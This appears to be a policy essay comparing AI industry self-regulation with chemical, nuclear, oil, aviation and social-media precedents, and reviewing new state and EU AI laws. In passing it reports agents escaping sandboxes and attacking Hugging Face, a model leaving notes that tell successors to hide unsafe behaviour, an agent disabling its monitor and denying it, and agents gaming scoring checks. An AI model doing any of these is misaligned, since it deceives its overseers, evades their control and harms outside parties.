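- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These are serious choices. Transluce had spent part of the autumn tracing attempted hacks to OpenAI's agents, so OpenAI can't have chosen it for being deferential. Apollo's question is also practical, because OpenAI had found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

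The access is a long way from an employee's, though. The table compares Apollo's terms at OpenAI with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| What they can examine | Models, safety practices and risk management | Agreed claims about selected models and periods |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages staff to speak as they would to colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
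| Publication | Anthropic can't block it | Apollo publishes its conclusions; OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |
| Redactions | Narrow categories; METR can comment on them | Confidential information; Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

The evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but isn't on the company's list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with staff matter because "they help you find your blind spots". She added that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators who can't read these messages or speak freely with worried employees would have trouble discovering that warnings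 were not reaching the people in charge, as happened before the July attack.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Like other AI companies, it also worries, reasonably, that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, and METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic faces the same risk but has accepted more of it.

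Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks people should welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but should also say plainly that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He points out that OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and doesn't mention the stronger promise Altman made in September. The accord was meant to raise standards and may do so for some signatories, but it also gave OpenAI a weaker promise to be measured against.

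ITPro interprets the reference to the accord differently, as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. California had sued the company the same week. If ITPro is right, the programme is poor evidence of what a developer will do without pressure, although it suggests that pressure can have some effect even without a statute.

Apollo will publish two reports, which should show how much the restrictions matter. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. The company would therefore find it difficult to hide that something is missing, but the public might still not find out what it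 was.

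## How self-regulation has worked in other industries

The White House accord and the use of embedded evaluators are only months old, so there is little evidence of what they will achieve. Other industries have policed their own safety for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. The most useful comparisons are with companies that clearly knew how to reduce the danger, because Huang assumes AI developers do too.

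### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the reputation of every chemical company, because most people didn't distinguish between them. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to take part.

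Members agreed to ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). The codes told companies which procedures and staff to have, but set no targets for results. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and nobody outside it checked. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

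King and Lenox could test the programme because federal law had required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. Their data cover 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

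The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, and to pollute more than similar companies. After joining, they improved their scores more slowly than non-members did. From 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by less than two. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, so companies evidently had ways to pollute less. King and Lenox suggest that membership protected poor performers by making it harder for outsiders to tell them from good ones.

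The difference in scores is no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox control for fixed differences between companies. That test relies only on companies that joined or left Responsible Care during the period, and few did. The study is therefore better evidence that the program didn't help than that it did harm.

A more basic problem is that companies chose whether to join. If those that joined found pollution hardest to cut, the programme would look less effective than it was. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger address this by looking at the pressures on a company's other plants. Suppose officials in New Jersey push Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. This gives Dow more reason to join Responsible Care but doesn't directly change what its Louisiana plant emits. If Dow joins because of such pressure and the Louisiana plant's pollution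 then changes, the programme is more likely to be the cause.

That working paper found no overall reduction in pollution at members' plants, and some versions of the test found an increase of 7% to 9%. The published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), used more plants and found an increase of 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of that decline. The size of the effect depends on the method, but neither version found a benefit on average.

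Members do seem to have had fewer accidents. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer per 100 plants each year, depending on the method. This may be because an explosion injures a company's own workers and stops its production, whereas other people breathe most of its pollution. If so, we should expect AI developers to be better at preventing accidents that hurt themselves than attacks on others. OpenAI did notice incidents faster when agents interfered with its own systems.

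The association changed its programme in response to critics. In 2002 it told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 it required every member to be certified by an independent third party. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the requirement and found no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* found no significant effect on accidents either.

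These results cast doubt on the expectation, which Huang shares, that outside auditors will make self-regulation work. Perhaps the certifiers mostly confirmed that companies had the right procedures, and those procedures never required a particular result. The White House accord carries the same risk, since an auditor could confirm that a laboratory monitors its agents without finding out whether anyone acts on the alerts.

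### Peer inspection at nuclear power stations

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station. In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered whether oil companies should copy INPO, and gave one of the fullest accounts of how it works.

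At that time 26 utilities ran 66 nuclear sites, and INPO inspected each one every two years. A team of about 20 spent two weeks studying the site's data and two weeks at the site. About a third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry, some for that inspection only. INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5, and a 5 meant a shutdown. Once a year INPO's president read out every grade to the 26 chief executives in private, and any whose site got a 4 had to explain it immediately. The industry's mutual insurer could also see the grades, and charged the best sites lower premiums.

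INPO gained its reputation for toughness at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania where its inspectors found serious problems from 1984, including employees asleep on the job. The operator's response didn't satisfy INPO, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An INPO panel condemned the operator's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

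The results since then look good. According to the National Commission, automatic emergency shutdowns have become much rarer, and the rate of radiation accidents has fallen to a sixth of its level in the 1980s. Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026) quotes the NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

However, the evidence that INPO worked is weaker in one respect than the evidence that Responsible Care did not. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Federal rules also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so plants would probably have become somewhat safer even without INPO. The case for INPO relies mostly on the judgement of people who have seen it at work, but they broadly agree, and they include the regulator.

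### Why INPO could be strict

INPO had no legal authority over utilities, as Congress's audit office noted in *Nuclear Regulation* (GAO, 1991). But in its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them, according to World Nuclear News in *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. It could do so partly because a utility that ignored INPO might have to deal with the NRC, the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" in a description quoted by King and Lenox. INPO tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants, and the NRC can close those plants.

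The utilities also shared the consequences of each other's mistakes. Three Mile Island stopped the whole American industry from expanding for more than three decades, even the companies that had done nothing wrong. The nuclear commentator Devanney argues that money mattered more than the regulator. Under the Price-Anderson Act, utilities have to help pay for a serious accident at anyone's plant, which he calls a "suicide pact". INPO is probably the best example for people who think an industry can police itself, since, as Devanney points out, no legislation or executive order created it. But Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, so even on his account a statute gave the utilities their reason to watch each other.

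Utilities also competed much less than AI developers do. Each mostly served its own region, so it could lend its best engineers to a struggling neighbour without losing customers. An AI developer that lent out its engineers would help a rival catch up.

Some of these conditions are now weakening. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors has joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Many of the newcomers have never built a reactor and haven't seen what INPO membership might do for them. The NRC also plans fewer inspections of existing plants, which Nieh justifies by citing the strength of the industry's safety culture. INPO may lose some of the power behind its success if that success persuades the NRC to reduce its oversight.

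### Oil companies under two sets of rules

Offshore drilling suggests more directly what a regulator adds, because many of the same companies work on both sides of the Atlantic. From 2004 to 2009, workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, according to the National Commission. Britain began requiring operators to write safety cases soon after the Piper Alpha rig explosion of 1988. In the United States, the American Petroleum Institute opposed a similar requirement for years, preferring voluntary practices. The government introduced one only after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010.

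Many operators in the Gulf of Mexico already used such systems in the North Sea, so they knew how to run them, but they didn't always do so where the law made them optional. Differences in the work could explain part of the gap in deaths, though probably not all of it.

The petroleum institute also wrote the industry's technical standards while acting as its main lobbyist. One industry representative told the commission that these standards had become the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could already meet. INPO avoids this conflict by working on nuclear safety "and nothing else", according to Ellis, a former head of INPO.

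### Boeing's 737 MAX

In civil aviation, companies have helped the regulator instead of replacing it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' engineers to approve technical data on the agency's behalf. The National Commission praised this in 2011 as a good example of government and industry sharing experts. Aviation's safety record supported the praise, as the number of flights rose at least tenfold between 1955 and 1991 while major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five.

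Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing knew how to guard against this. The plane had two such sensors, and the repaired system compares them.

By then Boeing itself appointed and managed the employees who acted for the FAA. It was also trying to catch up with a new Airbus, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of a million dollars a plane if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Because of this deception, the manuals and training materials did not mention the system.

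Boeing had nearly every commercial reason to be careful. Passengers avoid planes they think are dangerous, and the crashes cost the company more than 20 billion dollars. Neither those incentives nor the FAA, which depended on Boeing for its understanding of the design, prevented the mistake. But the FAA had the legal power to ground the plane. It did so later than most other regulators, then kept the plane out of service for 20 months until it had approved the repairs. Huang says a laboratory that can't control its experiments should shut down, and in aviation a regulator has the authority to order a halt.

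### Meta's oversight of itself

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission until 2025, points to the internet industry. She writes that Meta began setting up its own oversight around 2018, and that this seemed intended mainly to keep the government from intervening. Almost a decade later, she says, jury trials revealed that the company had been concealing evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers.

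Meta could have changed what it recommended to young users or limited their accounts. Its best-known reform, an Oversight Board of outside experts, mostly reviews decisions about individual posts. The board can review those decisions independently and still have little influence on how the product affects young users. OpenAI's evaluators could be limited in the same way by their agreed questions.

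Khan makes the comparison briefly in an opinion article, and she chose a company that suits her argument. She partly agrees with Huang, since she thinks existing law already covers much of what AI companies do and that prosecutors should use it, but she also wants Congress to legislate. The Meta case suggests that enforcing existing law can take a long time when the company holds the evidence.

### Gavoor's case for self-regulation

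Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, reaches the opposite conclusion, mainly because he thinks the American government's capacity to regulate is limited. *Governing AI Without Agencies* (Gavoor, 2026) argues that Congress is slow and divided, and that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge an agency's rules. Federal policy also changes with each president. He therefore expects industry bodies to do much of the regulating in the near future. The strict bodies he describes would write enforceable rules, audit their members and punish offenders by withdrawing membership, certification or access to the market. The government would support them, for instance through its purchasing.

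Gavoor's paper draws on existing self-regulatory bodies. The most notable example, according to a City Journal article endorsing the paper, is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The libertarian Cato Institute says that FINRA and its predecessors have written rules, inspected firms and expelled some of them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and reviews its rules.

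FINRA shows that a private body can enforce rules on its own industry, but it is a poor argument against new law, because Congress generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. In 2004 the SEC tried a more voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks. It abandoned the programme four years later, during a financial crisis, and the SEC's chairman called it "fundamentally flawed". FINRA also has critics on the right. In *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), the Washington Examiner recalls publishing an article the year before that attacked such bodies as opaque and unaccountable.

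Gavoor is more convincing about the weaknesses of public agencies. Legal definitions of a technology go out of date, and agencies find it hard to hire people who understand it. INPO avoided the hiring problem by matching the industry's salaries, which a government department usually can't do.

City Journal adds that regulation normally arrives decades after an invention, so the AI industry still has a little time. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* treats the same delay as a reason not to wait. Doctors had identified black lung disease by the middle of the 19th century, but the federal government did not regulate coal dust until 1969, and miners' health suffered in the meantime.

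### What frontier AI has and lacks

King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and have clear and impartial ways to judge whether members comply. The other cases suggest that self-regulation also works better when there are few companies, they share losses, and outsiders can see their failures.

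| Feature | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Expulsion, never used | Low grades, higher premiums, shutdown | None in the accord |
| Outside inspection | None | Every site, every two years | Some developers, by invitation |
| Authority behind it | Pollution laws, but nobody enforced the codes | A regulator that can close plants | No federal equivalent of the NRC |
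| Number of companies | About 180 | 26 utilities in 2011 | A handful |
| Shared losses | Reputation | Reputation and accident costs | Reputation, to some extent |
| Visible failures | Emissions reports required by law | Problems reported to INPO and the NRC | Mostly what developers or victims disclose |

The AI industry's main advantage for self-regulation is its small number of frontier companies. All the major frontier laboratories except xAI already belong to the same industry body, according to Lawfare, and xAI signed the White House accord. So few companies could monitor one another fairly closely, though developers abroad and those that publish their model weights might not join.

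AI developers share only part of each other's losses. The July attack led to calls to regulate the whole industry, but OpenAI's rivals did not have to compensate Hugging Face. A developer might gain customers from a competitor's accident, which was hardly possible for a nuclear utility after Three Mile Island.

Penalties are the hardest thing for the industry to supply by itself. King and Lenox say the chemical association was lenient partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other. Gavoor also considers antitrust the main limit on private governance. The Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* explains that copying INPO in the oil industry raised concerns about both antitrust and trade secrets. AI companies have both problems, and already face an antitrust suit. An AI industry body with strong penalties might therefore need a new law to permit them.

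The threat of regulation could make up for weak penalties. City Journal quotes Gavoor as saying that companies govern themselves partly "to stave off federal or state intervention". Trump's promise never to stifle AI weakens the federal threat, but states and courts still provide some pressure.

Outsiders also have much less evidence about AI developers than King and Lenox had about chemical companies, which were legally required to report their emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. There is no comparable public record of how often AI agents leave their test environments. Without one, an AI version of Responsible Care could fail for years while its members sincerely reported progress.

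### How far the comparison goes

These cases are a biased sample, because commissions and economists study industries that have had disasters, and a programme that prevented them would attract less attention. King and Lenox warn that they studied a single case. Most of the companies also operated under some public regulation, so their records can't show how an industry does with almost none.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear reactors do. INPO's two-year inspection cycle suits reactors that run for decades, but OpenAI released Astra in September and its successor in November. An AI inspectorate would have to be present nearly all the time, as METR's researchers are at Anthropic. Speed is a problem for legislators too, and Gavoor could fairly say that an industry body can revise its rules faster than Congress can.

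The older products also could not look for gaps in their own safeguards. MCAS acted without the pilots' consent, but it responded to a false reading in a predictable way, and engineers could repair it once they understood the fault. The nearest precedent for a model that recognises a test is probably Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen's engineers had written the software to do that, so investigators could find the code and the people responsible. If an AI model learns to behave differently under inspection, the results may mislead its developer as much as the inspector.

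## What the first AI laws have changed

The American AI laws passed so far mostly require developers to write their own safety rules, publish them and keep to them. This gives some promises legal force, but the companies still decide what to promise. No American law limits what a frontier model may do in a way comparable to the legal limit on car emissions that made Volkswagen's software a scandal.

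### What the statutes require

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company recognises a dangerous model, which safeguards it applies, how it protects the weights, and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally. Before releasing a model, the company must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage.

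The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes in an analysis that SB 53 sets no particular standards for any of this. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. No California agency can send weak rules back for improvement, as a public agency could under the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

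New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires the same kind of framework and report as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It differs mainly in that it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rulemaking power may matter more than the deadline, because the office can fill gaps without waiting for legislators.

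Illinois enacted its own law, SB 315, in early July 2026. It was the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law requires annual audits and covers the auditor's access and what the company publishes about the results, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. But the auditor checks compliance, and a company can easily comply with an undemanding framework. In the chemical industry, companies passed their audits with no discernible effect on their emissions.

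The European Union's AI Act requires more. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, which the Act presumes to carry "systemic risk". Developers have to test these models, reduce the risks they find, secure the weights and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including by demanding information, evaluating models itself and imposing fines.

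| Law | Main duties | Who is covered | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Test models and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure weights | Providers of general-purpose models; strictest duties above 10^25 operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
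| New York RAISE Act | As California, but incidents within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | Much the same developers as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As California, but incidents within 72 hours; annual independent audit | Much the same developers as California; audits only above $500 million in revenue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |

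### Telling the state and stopping a model

SB 53 gives nobody the power to halt a training run or block a release. The attorney general can sue for a penalty, but the maximum for one violation is about 0.001% of what Anthropic raised when it went public in November. The first version of New York's RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, but the state cut both figures by at least 90% in the final text.

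Fines of this size won't deter a company in a close race. A developer that expected a month's lead to be worth $100 million could break the rule, pay the fine and still come out well ahead. The laws may still deter companies because a violation would be embarrassing, or because proof of one would help other plaintiffs. The EU's fines are much larger, up to $1.5 billion for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

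The AI Act also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. None of the three states' laws seems to contain a similar power to curb a system. But this power applies to models offered on the European market. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and most were instances of a research model that the company never meant to sell, so withdrawing it from sale would have made no difference.

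SB 53 has a similar gap. A developer must publish a report on a model only when it makes the model available to others. For internal use, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, normally every three months. Officials may therefore learn about models that customers never see, but the law exempts these summaries from public records requests, along with incident reports and whistleblower reports. The exemption is defensible, since a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker. But it means that SB 53 does much less for customers, on whom Huang's market forces depend, than for officials.

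### An attack that developers need not report

The Hugging Face break-in was the first serious test of the California law, and the law did not require OpenAI to report it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Developers have to report only a "critical safety incident", which covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as any death or injury that results from tampering with or stealing weights or from losing control of a model. The attack injured nobody and did far less than a billion dollars of damage.

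Even when nobody is injured, a developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. KQED explains that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion seems slightly narrower, because it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and ExploitGym was a test of hacking. The agents' efforts to fool a scoring check might therefore have been reportable. But OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether they showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it could easily have decided that they didn't.

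The Astra agent that removed its own monitor in October, then denied doing so, fits the definition better because it was doing ordinary work at the time. OpenAI published that case two weeks later. The reports are confidential, so the public doesn't know whether OpenAI also told the state. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed, which should at least show how many reports the office gets.

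State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers it a strong law but that more work is needed. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, partly because he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argues in Mission Local that SB 1047 would have allowed mandatory audits to begin and required companies to take precautions against losing control of their models. We can't know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. But two outside researchers found several holes in OpenAI's monitoring within three weeks that summer, so an auditor who arrived in the spring might well have found some of them.

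The deadline would have mattered if the definition of a reportable incident had been wider. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over its package store. If it had been required to report this, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the attack began. But New York's definition, as the insurance publisher IRMI sets it out, also counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and makes the same exception for evaluations. New York will therefore get reports sooner than California, but probably of the same few events.

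Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). These deadlines do little about slow detection. California's deadline is counted from when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI took more than two months to discover that a model had spent a stranger's cryptocurrency.

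European rules look better suited to this kind of event. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise to submit an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody was hurt. It is less clear how far this promise covers a research model that no European can use.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a substantial danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. Directors and officers must receive the reports at least once a quarter. These measures might not have helped in June, because they depend on employees being alarmed enough to report, and the OpenAI staff who saw the agents' message board thought nobody needed to stop the run.

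### The older laws that Huang wants applied

Huang told Klein that existing law only needed applying, which several governments had already begun to do. Khan lists the main kinds of law that could apply: product liability for defective or dangerous goods, negligence for carelessness that injures others, consumer protection law for unfair and deceptive practices, and criminal law for the worst conduct. She notes that several judges have let such suits against AI companies go past the initial stage.

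The largest test so far is California's suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November. Its two claims rest on the state's law against unfair competition and on public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), and both kinds of law are far older than AI.

The unfair competition claim is partly about OpenAI's public statements. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public of robust monitoring and secure test environments while breaking its own policies and ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. If a court agrees, a developer's published safety promises will be enforceable to some degree even where no AI statute applies. A company could respond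 by promising less, but SB 53 makes that harder because it requires large developers to publish a framework and forbids materially misleading statements about it.

The nuisance claim is bolder. California argues that unsafe testing threatens businesses, public institutions and internet users generally, and that this potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. States have used nuisance law against makers of lead paint and opioids with mixed results, and it is hard to predict how a court will rule here.

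The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to pay $2,500 each per violation. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might instead count each customer misled by a statement, in which case the total could be enormous.

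The state is also asking for an injunction, which is probably the most important part of the case. A judge who finds a public nuisance can order the company to stop it. California's old nuisance law could therefore give a court more power over how OpenAI tests its models than the state's new AI law gives to anyone. Huang can fairly cite this as evidence that the legal system already has strong remedies. But the order would come after the break-in and after the state had won its case. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

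OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that the company had published. He has a point about incentives, because Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents had disabled their monitors. A developer that searches its records and publishes what it finds gives prosecutors material that they wouldn't get from a rival that investigates less. Unless every company has to disclose the same things, liability can penalise the companies that disclose more.

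California Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI has not been candid enough. His office served a subpoena on 30 September, which its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to do so.

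The attorney general's inquiry produced a figure that OpenAI's voluntary disclosures had not. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office about more than 80 losses of control. The figure does not mean there were 80 attacks, but the admission is some of the best evidence that legal compulsion can get information out of a developer, though not as much as the investigators want.

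Other authorities are at an earlier stage. A senior official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories over possible dangers to consumers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls the investigation the first official American enforcement action to look into rogue agents. It also reports that a coalition of attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, is seeking information from OpenAI about the break-in. The coalition includes Texas, Alabama and Utah, so Republican-run states are involved too.

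Most of the remaining suits concern people whom chatbots may have hurt. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging that it harms children and gives dangerous medical advice. British Columbia is suing over a mass shooting at a school, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). These cases fit familiar law fairly well because they involve identifiable victims and a product the public uses. They may make chatbots safer, but they give developers little reason to isolate internal tests.

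The July attack would be hard to prosecute as a crime. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, it would likely have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the Act's main offences require someone to access a computer knowingly or intentionally without permission. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would have trouble finding a person with the necessary intent. Khan nevertheless wants enforcers to hold executives accountable immediately.

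### Whether companies behave differently

The clearest effect of the AI statutes is on companies' paperwork. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets out how the company meets its Californian and European duties, and Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. But 12 companies had already published frameworks by the end of that year, and California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had made this an industry practice. The law mainly added a penalty for failing to do it.

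That penalty led to a dispute within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February and rated it High for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of leaving out safeguards its own framework required for such models. Those safeguards were meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

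OpenAI answered that they were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. It had relied instead on indirect tests and expert judgement. Calvin replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 seems to have followed.

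Before January, a company could dismiss the charge that it had broken its own framework, but now breaking it may violate state law. The quickest way for a company to avoid a future charge, however, is to write a looser framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

The Future of Life Institute's latest index, which KQED cites, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause if they approached certain dangers. SB 53 didn't stop them from doing so and wasn't written to. The pauses later in the year came after an attack and amid political pressure and several investigations, so there is no good way to isolate the effect of the statutes.

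Europe should eventually offer a better comparison. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it. If signatories report more incidents or test more thoroughly than Meta, the code might be the reason, though careful companies may also be more likely to sign. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge their effect. New York's law hasn't taken effect, and the first Illinois audit is more than a year away.

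### What the laws cost

There is just as little evidence of the laws' costs. The American laws largely spare small companies, because few can afford to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. One that did so with less than $500 million in revenue would owe California only a short report on each model, with details such as its release date and intended uses, and reports of any critical incidents. This weakens the charge of regulatory capture, at least for these laws, because any handicap they impose falls on the largest companies.

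New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its disclosure scheme, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The bigger expense is probably staff time, which depends on how much the states' requirements differ. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the three laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard, whereas Wiley calls New York's another unique state standard. The required frameworks and reports overlap heavily. The deadlines differ, but a company can satisfy all three states by always meeting the shortest one, which is 72 hours for most incidents and 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger.

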